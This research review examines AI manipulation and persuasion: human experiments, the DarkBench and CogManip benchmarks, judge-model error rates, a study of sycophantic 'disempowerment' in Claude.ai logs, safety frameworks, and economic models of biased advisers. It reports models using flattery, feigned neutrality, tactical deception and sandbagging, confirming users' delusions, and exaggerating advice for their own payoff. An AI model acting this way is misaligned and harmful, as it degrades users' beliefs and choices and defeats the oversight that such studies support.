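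Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted success less well than counting all of them. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so a model can be both persuasive and accurate. But a developer who trained a model purely to persuade would have little reason to expect it to stay accurate, since the audience doesn't reward accuracy.

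This complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. Many true claims in quick succession might therefore degrade someone's reasoning without containing any of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

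The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised 7p more per person and the AI raised 21p more. Unlike the campaign groups in Akbulut and colleagues' studies, this charity was real. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can change what people do with small sums, but giving to Save the Children is not really a harm.

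Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among these, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months, when people received another £1 and decided again.

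How reassuring this is depends on the decision. A voter who hears an argument in March may have forgotten it by November, but a client who buys a risky fund on the day of the conversation still owns it after her enthusiasm fades. People may also talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Warnings during a conversation

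Another way to test for manipulation is to explain the influence to people and see whether they still go along with it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, did this during the conversation. They adapted the adviser with a harmful aim from Shen and colleagues and had 488 people ask it for advice. About half saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a label that those people could click to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

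People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The warnings also lowered trust in the adviser's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. They had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow the advice, and 40% of the messages from the warned group showed no resistance. When people in this group pushed back, they usually disputed the adviser's claims or asked it to be more specific, and seldom accused it of having an agenda.

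This result is promising, but it depended on labels taken from the adviser's own plan, in which the adviser had to name its tactic and aim before writing each reply. A real manipulative system wouldn't supply such a plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance would predict, and the two humans agreed with each other only moderately. The 78% is therefore closer to an estimate of what a perfect detector could achieve than of what a product could do now.

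Some of the reduction may also come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has been told that a chatbot is manipulating her may be reluctant to admit that it changed her mind. Participants made no choice with real consequences that could have been used to check this. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative adviser, so the results can't show whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them suspicious of all of it. Adding a third group that talked to an honest adviser and received some mistaken warnings about it would help to answer that.

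In the debriefing after the conversation, Smith and colleagues told both groups about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who were learning of the manipulation for the first time still rated the advice higher than those who had seen the warnings. Learning the truth afterwards may not completely undo a good first impression, which matters ethically because these experiments rely on debriefing to repair the effects of the deception. The researchers did not ask again about the belief itself, so it is unknown how much of the 15.3 points would have remained after the explanation.

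### Small stakes and susceptible people

For ethical reasons, volunteers in these studies stood to lose only a dollar or a few pounds, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. It is unclear which way these limits bias the results. People might think harder about their life savings than about a $1 bonus, but someone who is frightened or grieving might think less clearly than a paid volunteer. Volunteers also have to stay for a minimum number of messages, whereas a real client can close the window but may have trusted the same assistant for months. King says the behaviour Google DeepMind observed does not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and that the company is exploring ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations.

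Averages can also hide large effects on a small group. Suppose a real chatbot targeted only a susceptible 2% of users, as the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. If it moved those users by 50 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average change would be 0.02 × 50 = 1 point.

Individual changes in Shen and colleagues' study had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 22 points. With that much variation, and the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, an experiment would need about

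2 × 7.84 × (22/1)² ≈ 7,600

people in each group to detect a difference of 1 point. (The 7.84 comes from the two percentages.) Smith and colleagues had about 240 in each group, which was plenty for a difference of 12 points but would almost certainly miss this one.

Researchers could find such an effect with far fewer people if they recruited only those likely to be susceptible. If everyone in the group were susceptible, the average change would be the full 50 points. But researchers would need to know in advance who is susceptible, and they would be exposing the people most likely to be harmed to a system designed to manipulate them.

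## Measuring manipulative behaviour in models

Testers can study what a model writes instead of its effect on people, which avoids exposing anyone to a manipulative system. They give the model prompts designed to elicit manipulation, or have another language model play the person it is advising. A *judge model*, a language model instructed to label text, then labels which replies are manipulative. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but they measure only the propensity to manipulate, and the results depend heavily on the judge model.

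### One prompt, one reply

The simplest tests use a fixed list of prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, assembled 660 of them to look for *dark patterns*, a term for design tricks that get people to do things they didn't intend. The prompts cover six categories:

- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a friendship that keeps the user coming back
- sycophancy
- claiming human feelings or experiences
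- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it.

In one prompt, a user tells the model it seems friendly and asks to chat every day. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted. Claude 3 Opus replied that it enjoyed such conversations but couldn't commit to talking every day.

Fourteen models answered each prompt once. With GPT-4o as the judge, 48% of the replies showed the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. For the same replies, the figure was 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges agreed much more closely on the ranking. All three gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest overall rate and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest or joint highest.

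Kran and colleagues also had people label some of the replies. Their agreement statistics imply roughly the following split for every 100 labels, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| | People saw the pattern | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o saw the pattern** | 34 | 13 |
| **GPT-4o did not** | 1 | 52 |

GPT-4o missed almost none of the replies that people had flagged, but it also flagged 13 of the 65 they had cleared, a false-alarm rate of 20%. The overall rate would be about 35% by the human labels.

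Some of these replies aren't manipulative in the sense used here. For example, one prompt asks for an essay in which a doctor recommends starvation diets. A model that writes it may be doing harm, but it isn't manipulating the user who asked for it. The prompts are also designed to provoke such replies, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models give them in ordinary use. A single reply also can't show whether a model changes tactics when a client hesitates, and such changes are some of the best evidence of intent.

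### Conversations with a simulated user

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, test for this with conversations of four turns. They define 15 manipulative strategies in three groups:

| Group | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Information | Fabrication, faked authority, doubling down on an error, denying facts, blurring concepts, blaming the user's outlook for an outside problem |
| Emotion | Agreeing with a known error, flattery or exaggerated empathy, false urgency, fostering dependence, emotional blackmail |
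| Hidden strategy | Bluffing, feigned concessions, "tactical deception" (claiming to share the user's goal while steering away from it), "strategic sandbagging" (feigning neutrality) |

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 200 each for emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, civic issues, consumer advice and life planning. Yue and colleagues wrote a few examples by hand, had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate the rest, and removed faulty ones. In one consumer scenario, someone close to retirement has to invest a pension and can't accept any loss. The options are bank deposits, government bonds, and products that pay more but fluctuate, and sources describe the risks differently.

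GPT-4o plays the user, following a profile that includes the person's weaknesses. The model under test plays the assistant and receives a description of those weaknesses and a hidden objective, which it must never mention. Before each reply, it writes private notes on the user's state and on how it will pursue the objective next. After four turns, GPT-4o reads the replies and notes and scores each strategy from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. It also rates how well the user resisted, from 0 to 1.

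The test covered thirteen models and 13,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points each, significantly more than any of the other nine. The most common strategies were flattery, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging, while doubling down and denying facts never appeared. The four highest scorers are also among the most capable models in a public ranking based on users' votes. GPT-5.4 came second in that ranking but was not among the high scorers, so high capability doesn't necessarily lead to manipulation. However, the judge may have been lenient towards GPT-5.4, since both come from OpenAI. Kran and colleagues found signs that a Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models. Using a judge from another developer would help to rule out this bias.

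The set-up makes high scores likely. The assistant has a hidden aim, knows the user's weaknesses and has to plan how to use the conversation. The judge is instructed to count even subtle actions and not to "give 0 lightly". The scores therefore measure what a model does when an operator asks it to steer someone, but they give little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

Yue and colleagues also ran the scenarios with an instruction to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for fostering dependence and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for strategic sandbagging, tactical deception and blurring concepts rose. They suggest that the model may simply have become more cautious in its wording. If so, the judge is scoring some careful, balanced answers as feigned neutrality, and the main results for two of the three most common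 strategies may be inflated in the same way.

To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people assigned to each. Some of them gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while the judge's were mostly between 20 and 40, so Yue and colleagues put everyone's scores on a common scale. The judge's scores then had a correlation of 0.459 with the human scores, which they take as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. This is better than chance, but the judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the human ones (the square of 0.459). The rescaling also removes any information about whether the judge is too harsh overall, so an average of 30 has a clear meaning only in comparison with other models' averages.

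The simulated user is another weak point. Users resisted less when models had higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and scenario type. But the simulated user is instructed to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant targets its weaknesses, and the same judge scores both manipulation and resistance. The correlation may therefore reflect those instructions and the judge's consistency as much as any effect on real people. Simulated users are more useful for provoking manipulative behaviour, as they did when Williams and colleagues used them in training, than for estimating its effect.

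Results like these also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up study, uses a benchmark that counts how often models try to persuade someone of harmful or conspiratorial views. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried when the topic was conspiratorial. The follow-up reports that GPT and Claude models have since improved and that Gemini has got worse.

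### Rare behaviour and false alarms

A judge's false alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. Suppose a bank runs a judge on 1,000 of its fund adviser's replies, of which 20 (2%) are manipulative. The judge catches 90% of these, or 18. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49. The bank now has 67 flagged replies, and only

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

of them are manipulative. The apparent rate of manipulation is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. With the 20% false-alarm rate from DarkBench, only about 8% of the flagged replies would be manipulative.

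False alarms can also hide an increase in manipulation. If an update doubles the true rate to 4%, the judge flags 36 + 48 = 84 replies, only a quarter more than before.

The bank can correct for the errors if it knows how often they occur. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the apparent rate, then divides by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. This gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%, which is right. But the formula gives 0.8% if the bank thinks the false-alarm rate is 6%, and 3.1% if it thinks the rate is 4%. The bank would do better to have people read the 67 flagged replies and check a random sample of the others for what the judge missed.

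### Conversations with real users

Developers can also study how people use their products. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 62% of conversations that week used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or worked with it on this study. The team has published its classification instructions, but outsiders can't check the logs.

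The researchers looked for *disempowerment*, which is broader than manipulation. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values, whether or not anyone intended this. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to draft a public comment and send it even though it doesn't express her view.

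A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they rated from none to severe. They separately counted conversations with signs that disempowerment had happened, such as regret.

| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
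| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01–0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

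The AI seldom seems to have misled these users against their wishes. It distorted beliefs most often through sycophantic agreement and rarely through outright fabrication. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In some conversations, the AI agreed over dozens of exchanges that the user was the target of an organised conspiracy. In others, users asked what to text a partner and apparently sent the AI's answer word for word. Little of this would clearly count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent or planning, but it can still leave people with false beliefs.

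Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had written. The study reports phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but these come from summaries that a language model wrote to protect users' privacy, so they may not be exact quotations. Most people who had adopted a distorted belief expressed no regret and kept believing it. Any count based on regret will therefore miss many of the most thoroughly misled people, as well as those who regret something but never tell the AI.

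The same problem affects ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users had acted and regretted it. Users may also have given high ratings because the AI was helpful in other ways, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

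Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reinforce the behaviour. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the reply to each that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. This is better than following users' ratings, but it means this reward model did little to discourage the behaviour.

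The rates are uncertain, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. A small model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233 for Claude Opus 4.5 to classify. A rate of 0.076% of the original sample is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening, so a 1% false-alarm rate in the classifier could account for the entire figure. When the researchers compared the classifier with human ratings on 50 conversations, it chose exactly the same severity level 74% of the time. But even if it had made no false alarms in 50 conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The screening could also make the rates too low, because in a test the screening model removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

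The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was gradual, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

### From measurements to decisions

A developer has to decide what result would make it change or delay a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* uses *critical capability levels* for this. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. For each level, the framework sets out how to reduce the risk and how strong the model's security should be.

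Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risk domains, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. King calls the level exploratory and says the evaluations in Akbulut and colleagues' research are the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

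The word "substantially" leaves a lot to judgement. Akbulut and colleagues' odds ratios depend on how persuasive the comparison cards are, so a developer that set its threshold as an odds ratio could move a model above or below it by rewriting the cards. Benchmarks such as CogManip can't show whether a model has reached the level either, because the level depends on how far a model can change people, and counts of manipulative tactics have predicted that poorly.

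The level is also about misuse, so it fits cases like a fraudster instructing a model to deceive investors, but it fits the Claude.ai conversations badly because most of those users were looking for agreement and no third party was trying to exploit them. A model well below the threshold could still confirm thousands of delusions a day.

Other developers have handled persuasion differently. OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to the *Model Spec* and its usage policies. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. Conduct rules, such as those in the *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution, are easier to test with benchmarks and logs because a tester can count violations. The developer still has to decide how many violations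 are too many, and a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will report some violations even for a model that never manipulates anyone.

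## What a biased adviser can do to a rational person

Economists work out the most harm a biased adviser could do without exploiting any error in the client's reasoning. Counting a model's violations doesn't show this. They assume the client knows how the adviser behaves, revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and buys whichever fund then looks better. Real clients fall short of this, so the results are close to a best case for the client.

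### The most an adviser can sell

The client buys the risky fund if advice raises her estimate from 0.3 to at least 0.5. The one-in-five adviser sells it to 44 out of 100 clients. To see how many more clients an adviser could sell to, we assume for now that it can commit to a rule and that the client knows the rule.

The adviser should always say "risky" when the risky fund is better, because this makes a sale and also makes the word more believable. Let *x* be the probability that it says "risky" when the safe fund is better. A client who hears the word revises her estimate to

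0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*),

which is at least one half as long as 0.7*x* is no more than 0.3. The adviser can therefore raise *x* to 3/7. Out of 100 clients, 30 then hear "risky" when it is true and another 70 × 3/7 = 30 hear it when it is false. All 60 buy. The other 40 hear "safe", which the adviser says only when it is true, and buy the safe fund.

| Adviser's rule | Clients who buy the risky fund | Clients who get the better fund |
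|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | 70% |
| Always truthful | 30% | 100% |
| Falsely says "risky" 1 time in 5 | 44% | 86% |
| Falsely says "risky" 3 times in 7 | 60% | 70% |

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run but must report the results honestly. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still convicts 60% of defendants.

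When *x* is 3/7, a client who hears "risky" is indifferent between the funds, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the adviser prefers. This assumption matters little, because if she needed slightly more convincing, the adviser could lower *x* to 0.42. Her estimate would then rise to 50.5%, and the adviser would still sell to 59.4% of clients.

No rule can get more than 60% of clients to buy, however many messages it uses. A Bayesian's revised estimates must average out to her prior, so messages that raise her estimate must be balanced by others that lower it. Everyone who buys has an estimate of at least 0.5. If a share *s* of clients buy, the average estimate across all clients is therefore at least 0.5*s*. That average must equal the prior of 0.3, so *s* can't exceed 0.6.

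Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging requirement is the only restriction, so some rule produces any set of revised beliefs that averages to the prior. The problem can therefore be solved with a graph of the adviser's payoff against the client's estimate. The payoff is 0 for estimates below one half and 1 from there on. By mixing two messages, the adviser can reach any point on a straight line between two points on this graph. For a sceptical client, the best line runs from a payoff of 0 at an estimate of 0 to a payoff of 1 at an estimate of 0.5. At a prior of 0.3 the line's height is 0.6, which means the adviser can sell to 60% of clients. That share would be 20% at a prior of 0.1 and 90% at a prior of 0.45.

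### Why the advice doesn't hurt her on average

The client could ignore the adviser and always buy the safe fund, which would be right 70% of the time. She does something else only when a message makes it look at least as good, and since her probabilities are correct, doing so can't lower her expected payoff. This holds for any number of options and any motive the adviser might have. But the adviser can still keep her from gaining anything from the information. Under the 3/7 rule she gains nothing, although full disclosure would raise her expected payoff by 0.3.

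The average doesn't show the harm to individual clients. Without advice, the 30 clients for whom the risky fund is better end up in the wrong fund. With advice, those 30 get the right one, but 30 others, who would have got the right fund without advice, get the wrong one.

The guarantee also fails if her prior is wrong. Suppose the risky fund is really better only 10% of the time, but she still believes 30%. She buys it whenever she hears "risky", and gets the better fund 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/7 ≈ 61% of the time. If she had ignored the advice, she would have got the better fund 90% of the time. An adviser could therefore leave her much worse off by persuading her that risky funds usually do well before making its recommendation.

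Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out payments and any change in the client's payoffs, so their model does not cover an adviser that talks her into valuing boldness.

### Can an AI adviser commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow give two real settings where their assumption is reasonable. A company that registers a drug trial in advance commits to a test before knowing the result, and a software maker that offers a free trial lets customers see the result for themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that an adviser who can withhold results but not fake them can produce the same outcomes as one who must report everything, as long as the client knows which test the adviser ran.

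The assumption is harder to defend for AI advisers. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts, and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. A model's weights do partly fix how it will respond, but a client can't read a rule such as "3 times in 7" from them, and the operator can quickly change the model's instructions.

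Even without commitment, 60% is the most that any adviser could sell to this client by talking to her, provided she correctly understands how the adviser behaves. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior.

### Advice that nobody can check

Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they cost nothing to send and the listener can't verify them. Cheap talk is useless to the listener in the two-fund case, where the adviser always wants the sale. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that some information can get through when the adviser's interests partly agree with the listener's.

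Suppose the client is deciding what share of her savings to put in the risky fund. The best share for her, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows ω but wants her to invest ω + *b*, where *b* is its bias. She knows *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the share she chooses and the share that party prefers.

Suppose the adviser has a bias of 0.08. If she believed every number, an adviser that saw 0.50 would say 0.58. If she then subtracted 0.08 from whatever it said, it would say 0.66. Each correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, so she can't rely on exact numbers. She can still learn something from vague messages. If the only messages are "a little" and "a lot", an adviser that wants her to invest slightly more than a little won't say "a lot", because she would then invest more than it wants.

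In equilibrium, the adviser tells her only which of *N* intervals contains ω, and she invests the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would do better to move the boundary. Its ideal there is the boundary plus *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length *k* and the upper one has length *m*, their midpoints are *k*/2 below the boundary and *m*/2 above it. The point halfway between them is (*m* − *k*)/4 above the boundary, and setting this equal to *b* gives

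*m* = *k* + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4*b*. If the first has length *k*₁, then together they have length *Nk*₁ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which has to equal 1. The first interval can have a positive length only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.08, the left-hand side is 0.96 for three messages and 1.92 for four, so three is the maximum. The solution is:

| Message | Best share for the client | She invests |
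|---|---|---|
| "Almost nothing" | 0 to 0.013 | 0.007 |
| "Some" | 0.013 to 0.347 | 0.180 |
| "A lot" | 0.347 to 1 | 0.673 |

An adviser that sees 0.347 would most like her to invest 0.427. That amount is 0.247 away from both 0.180 and 0.673, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate.

The client's average loss is 0.026, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice and always invested half. The adviser's average loss is 0.033. If the adviser could commit to reporting ω exactly, its average loss would fall to 0.0064 and hers to zero. As in the two-fund case, both do worse because she has no reason to trust a precise answer.

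A smaller bias allows more detail. The maximum is seven messages at a bias of 0.01 and two at 0.12, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the adviser can't communicate anything. These are upper limits, since there are always equilibria with fewer messages, including one in which she ignores the adviser. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

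An adviser that learns by trial and error may never settle into any of these equilibria. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses an adviser trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from experience, and a client who is sophisticated but doesn't plan ahead. If their preferences conflict, the two never reach a stable language, although the paper proves a lower bound on welfare. Training may therefore not produce the three-message solution, which describes what a strategic adviser could sustain.

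### A limit on the client's gain

A real assistant might advise on dozens of decisions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, return to an adviser that can commit, and ask how much a user can gain from it over *n* yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of *n* funds is worth buying. The user gets a point for each correct answer, and the adviser gets a point each time the user answers yes. Let *R*₀ be the user's expected score from her prior alone. They prove that if the adviser uses a rule that is best for itself, her expected score is at most

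(*n* + *R*₀)/2.

Full information would give her *n*, so she gets at most half of the improvement that full information would bring. She can always expect at least *n*/2 from her prior, so her score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without the adviser.

The proof starts from a trade-off between the two scores. If the true answer to a question is yes, the user and the adviser can both get a point. If it is no, only one of them can. So in the single-fund case, the share of clients who get the better fund plus the share who buy the risky one can't exceed 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. All three advice rules in the earlier table reach this limit, so each extra sale means one fewer client gets the better fund.

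Yachbes and Tardos then show that the adviser can always secure a certain score. It draws a second, imaginary set of answers at random from the prior and tells the user that one of the two sets is the truth, without saying which. If either set has a yes for a question, the true answer is yes with at least 50% probability, so she answers yes. This usually isn't the adviser's best rule, but its best rule must score at least as well. The trade-off then limits how well the user can do under that best rule.

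For a single fund, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.85, while the client gets 0.70. The same is true of many funds if their results are independent, because the adviser can apply the 3/7 rule to each one separately. The client then gains nothing from any of the advice.

Correlations between the answers can help her, because a message that exaggerates one fund's prospects may reveal something about another's. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six questions in which the user scores 3.1 without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of about 1.26. The lowest limit on this ratio that holds in every case is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5. The gain is small when the answers are nearly independent. For instance, if every combination of answers is at least 90% as likely as it would be under independence, the adviser can add at most 0.1 correct answers per question.

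These results put an upper limit on how much *good* a misaligned adviser does, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The user's protection comes from the more general result that she does no worse than *R*₀. Both results depend on her knowing the adviser's rule and having the right prior. Yachbes and Tardos also assume that the adviser knows every answer, that all questions matter equally, and that when several rules are equally good for the adviser, it picks the one that is best for her. They consider only one adviser, and competition between several might lead them to reveal more information.

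### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues adapted the investment-share game to test eight language models. They told each model the value of ω, its bias and both parties' payoffs, and asked for a single message to the other party. They used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 values of ω for each combination of bias and prompt. They wrote one neutral prompt, one instructing the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressing honesty. With later additions, the test produced 39,569 messages.

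The models typically reported the exact value of ω plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.08 that was given 0.50 would report 0.58. On a scale where 1 means a message identifies ω and 0 means it reveals nothing, the average score at that bias was 0.85, compared with 0.22 for the three-message equilibrium. (The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format.) Scores were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

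The title *Truthful AI Advisors* overstates how truthful this behaviour is. The messages are informative to someone who knows the bias and subtracts it, but anyone who takes them at face value makes exactly the choice the adviser wants. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports, pooled across all three versions of the prompt, were within 0.002 of ω plus the bias, so the models must have been exaggerating even when the prompt stressed honesty.

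The researchers also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then stated a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. To test whether the reasoning models were working out the answer, the researchers then told them there were more intervals than is possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a correct interval in 9–35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, so the other three reasoning models may have been relying on the number they were given or recalling a textbook formula.

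Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can be strategically vague but have no propensity to be. Their test can't establish the lack of propensity, because vagueness wouldn't have benefited the models. The other party was a statistical program that had learned from each model's messages how to recover ω. Against that program, a model with a bias of 0.08 loses 0.0064 by being precise and 0.0327 by using the three-message solution. They acknowledge this and say the next experiment should use a setting where vagueness benefits the model.

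They also report that their original analysis was badly wrong. The program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51, though a human client would have understood both phrases. As a result, it classified GPT-5.5 as sending only two distinct messages in a test where the model had mostly stated the seven correct intervals. The researchers found the mistake by checking the text of the messages.

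Other tests also suggest that reasoning models handle these games better. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five models with published theory in 62 persuasion settings. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, matched the theory closely enough to be used in the paper's further experiments.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested models in ordinary arguments instead of numerical games. One model tried to raise another's support for a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The claims came from online debates and similar sources. The test covered 475 cases, with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener.

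| Persuader | Average shift after one round | Average shift after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade. The average shift it produced in the listener's position over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive with two listeners it had not trained against, so it had learned more than the quirks of a single model. The reward depended only on the listener's final position, so training did not distinguish sound arguments from misleading ones.

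These shifts are weak evidence about rational listeners. A Bayesian's beliefs after persuasion must average out to her prior, so if her stated position simply tracked her belief, persuasion couldn't move it in one direction on average. A consistent shift is possible if her position jumps when her belief crosses certain thresholds, as a decision to buy does, but it could also mean that the listener isn't updating rationally. The choice of listener mattered more than the choice of persuader. In one round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points and Mistral 7B by 1.48. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations. The reviewers generally found the listener's changes of mind reasonable, but that doesn't show that they would have changed their own minds by the same amount.

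The set-up also departs from the theory it is based on. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender commits to a rule before anyone knows the facts. During Cheng and You's training, the persuader saw the facts before writing its message, which is closer to cheap talk.

### Is this manipulation?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their sender as intending to manipulate the receiver's action, but they use the word loosely. Kamenica (2019) later defined persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and the people in his models understand how that information is generated. An adviser that openly follows the 3/7 rule is persuading in this sense. The client knows the rule and reasons correctly, so her estimate of 50% is right. She has not been manipulated under a definition that requires her reasoning to be bypassed or degraded.

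By most other accounts this isn't manipulation either, because the influence isn't hidden and leaves her with no mistaken belief. Even the word "risky", which is false half the time, doesn't deceive her, since she takes it to mean "this fund passed a test that the worse fund passes 3 times in 7". It is manipulation by Klenk's account, because the adviser chose the rule for the sales it would bring and would have used it whether or not it gave her any reasons.

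The client may still have a legitimate complaint. The adviser knew which fund was better and could have told her, and a human adviser with a duty to serve her interests would have been required to. This is agency loss without manipulation, and a rule that banned only manipulation would allow it. An adviser that never manipulated her could still leave her no better off, on average, than if she had no adviser.

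Withholding a fact works surprisingly badly on a rational person who knows the adviser has it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in *verifiable disclosure* games, an adviser can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the risky fund's annual fee is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 3%, and the client knows that the adviser has the fee schedule. If the fee is 1%, the adviser will disclose it. The client would then take silence to mean 2% or 3%, an average of 2.5%, so the adviser will disclose a 2% fee too. That leaves only 3%, so the client correctly concludes from silence that the fee is 3%.

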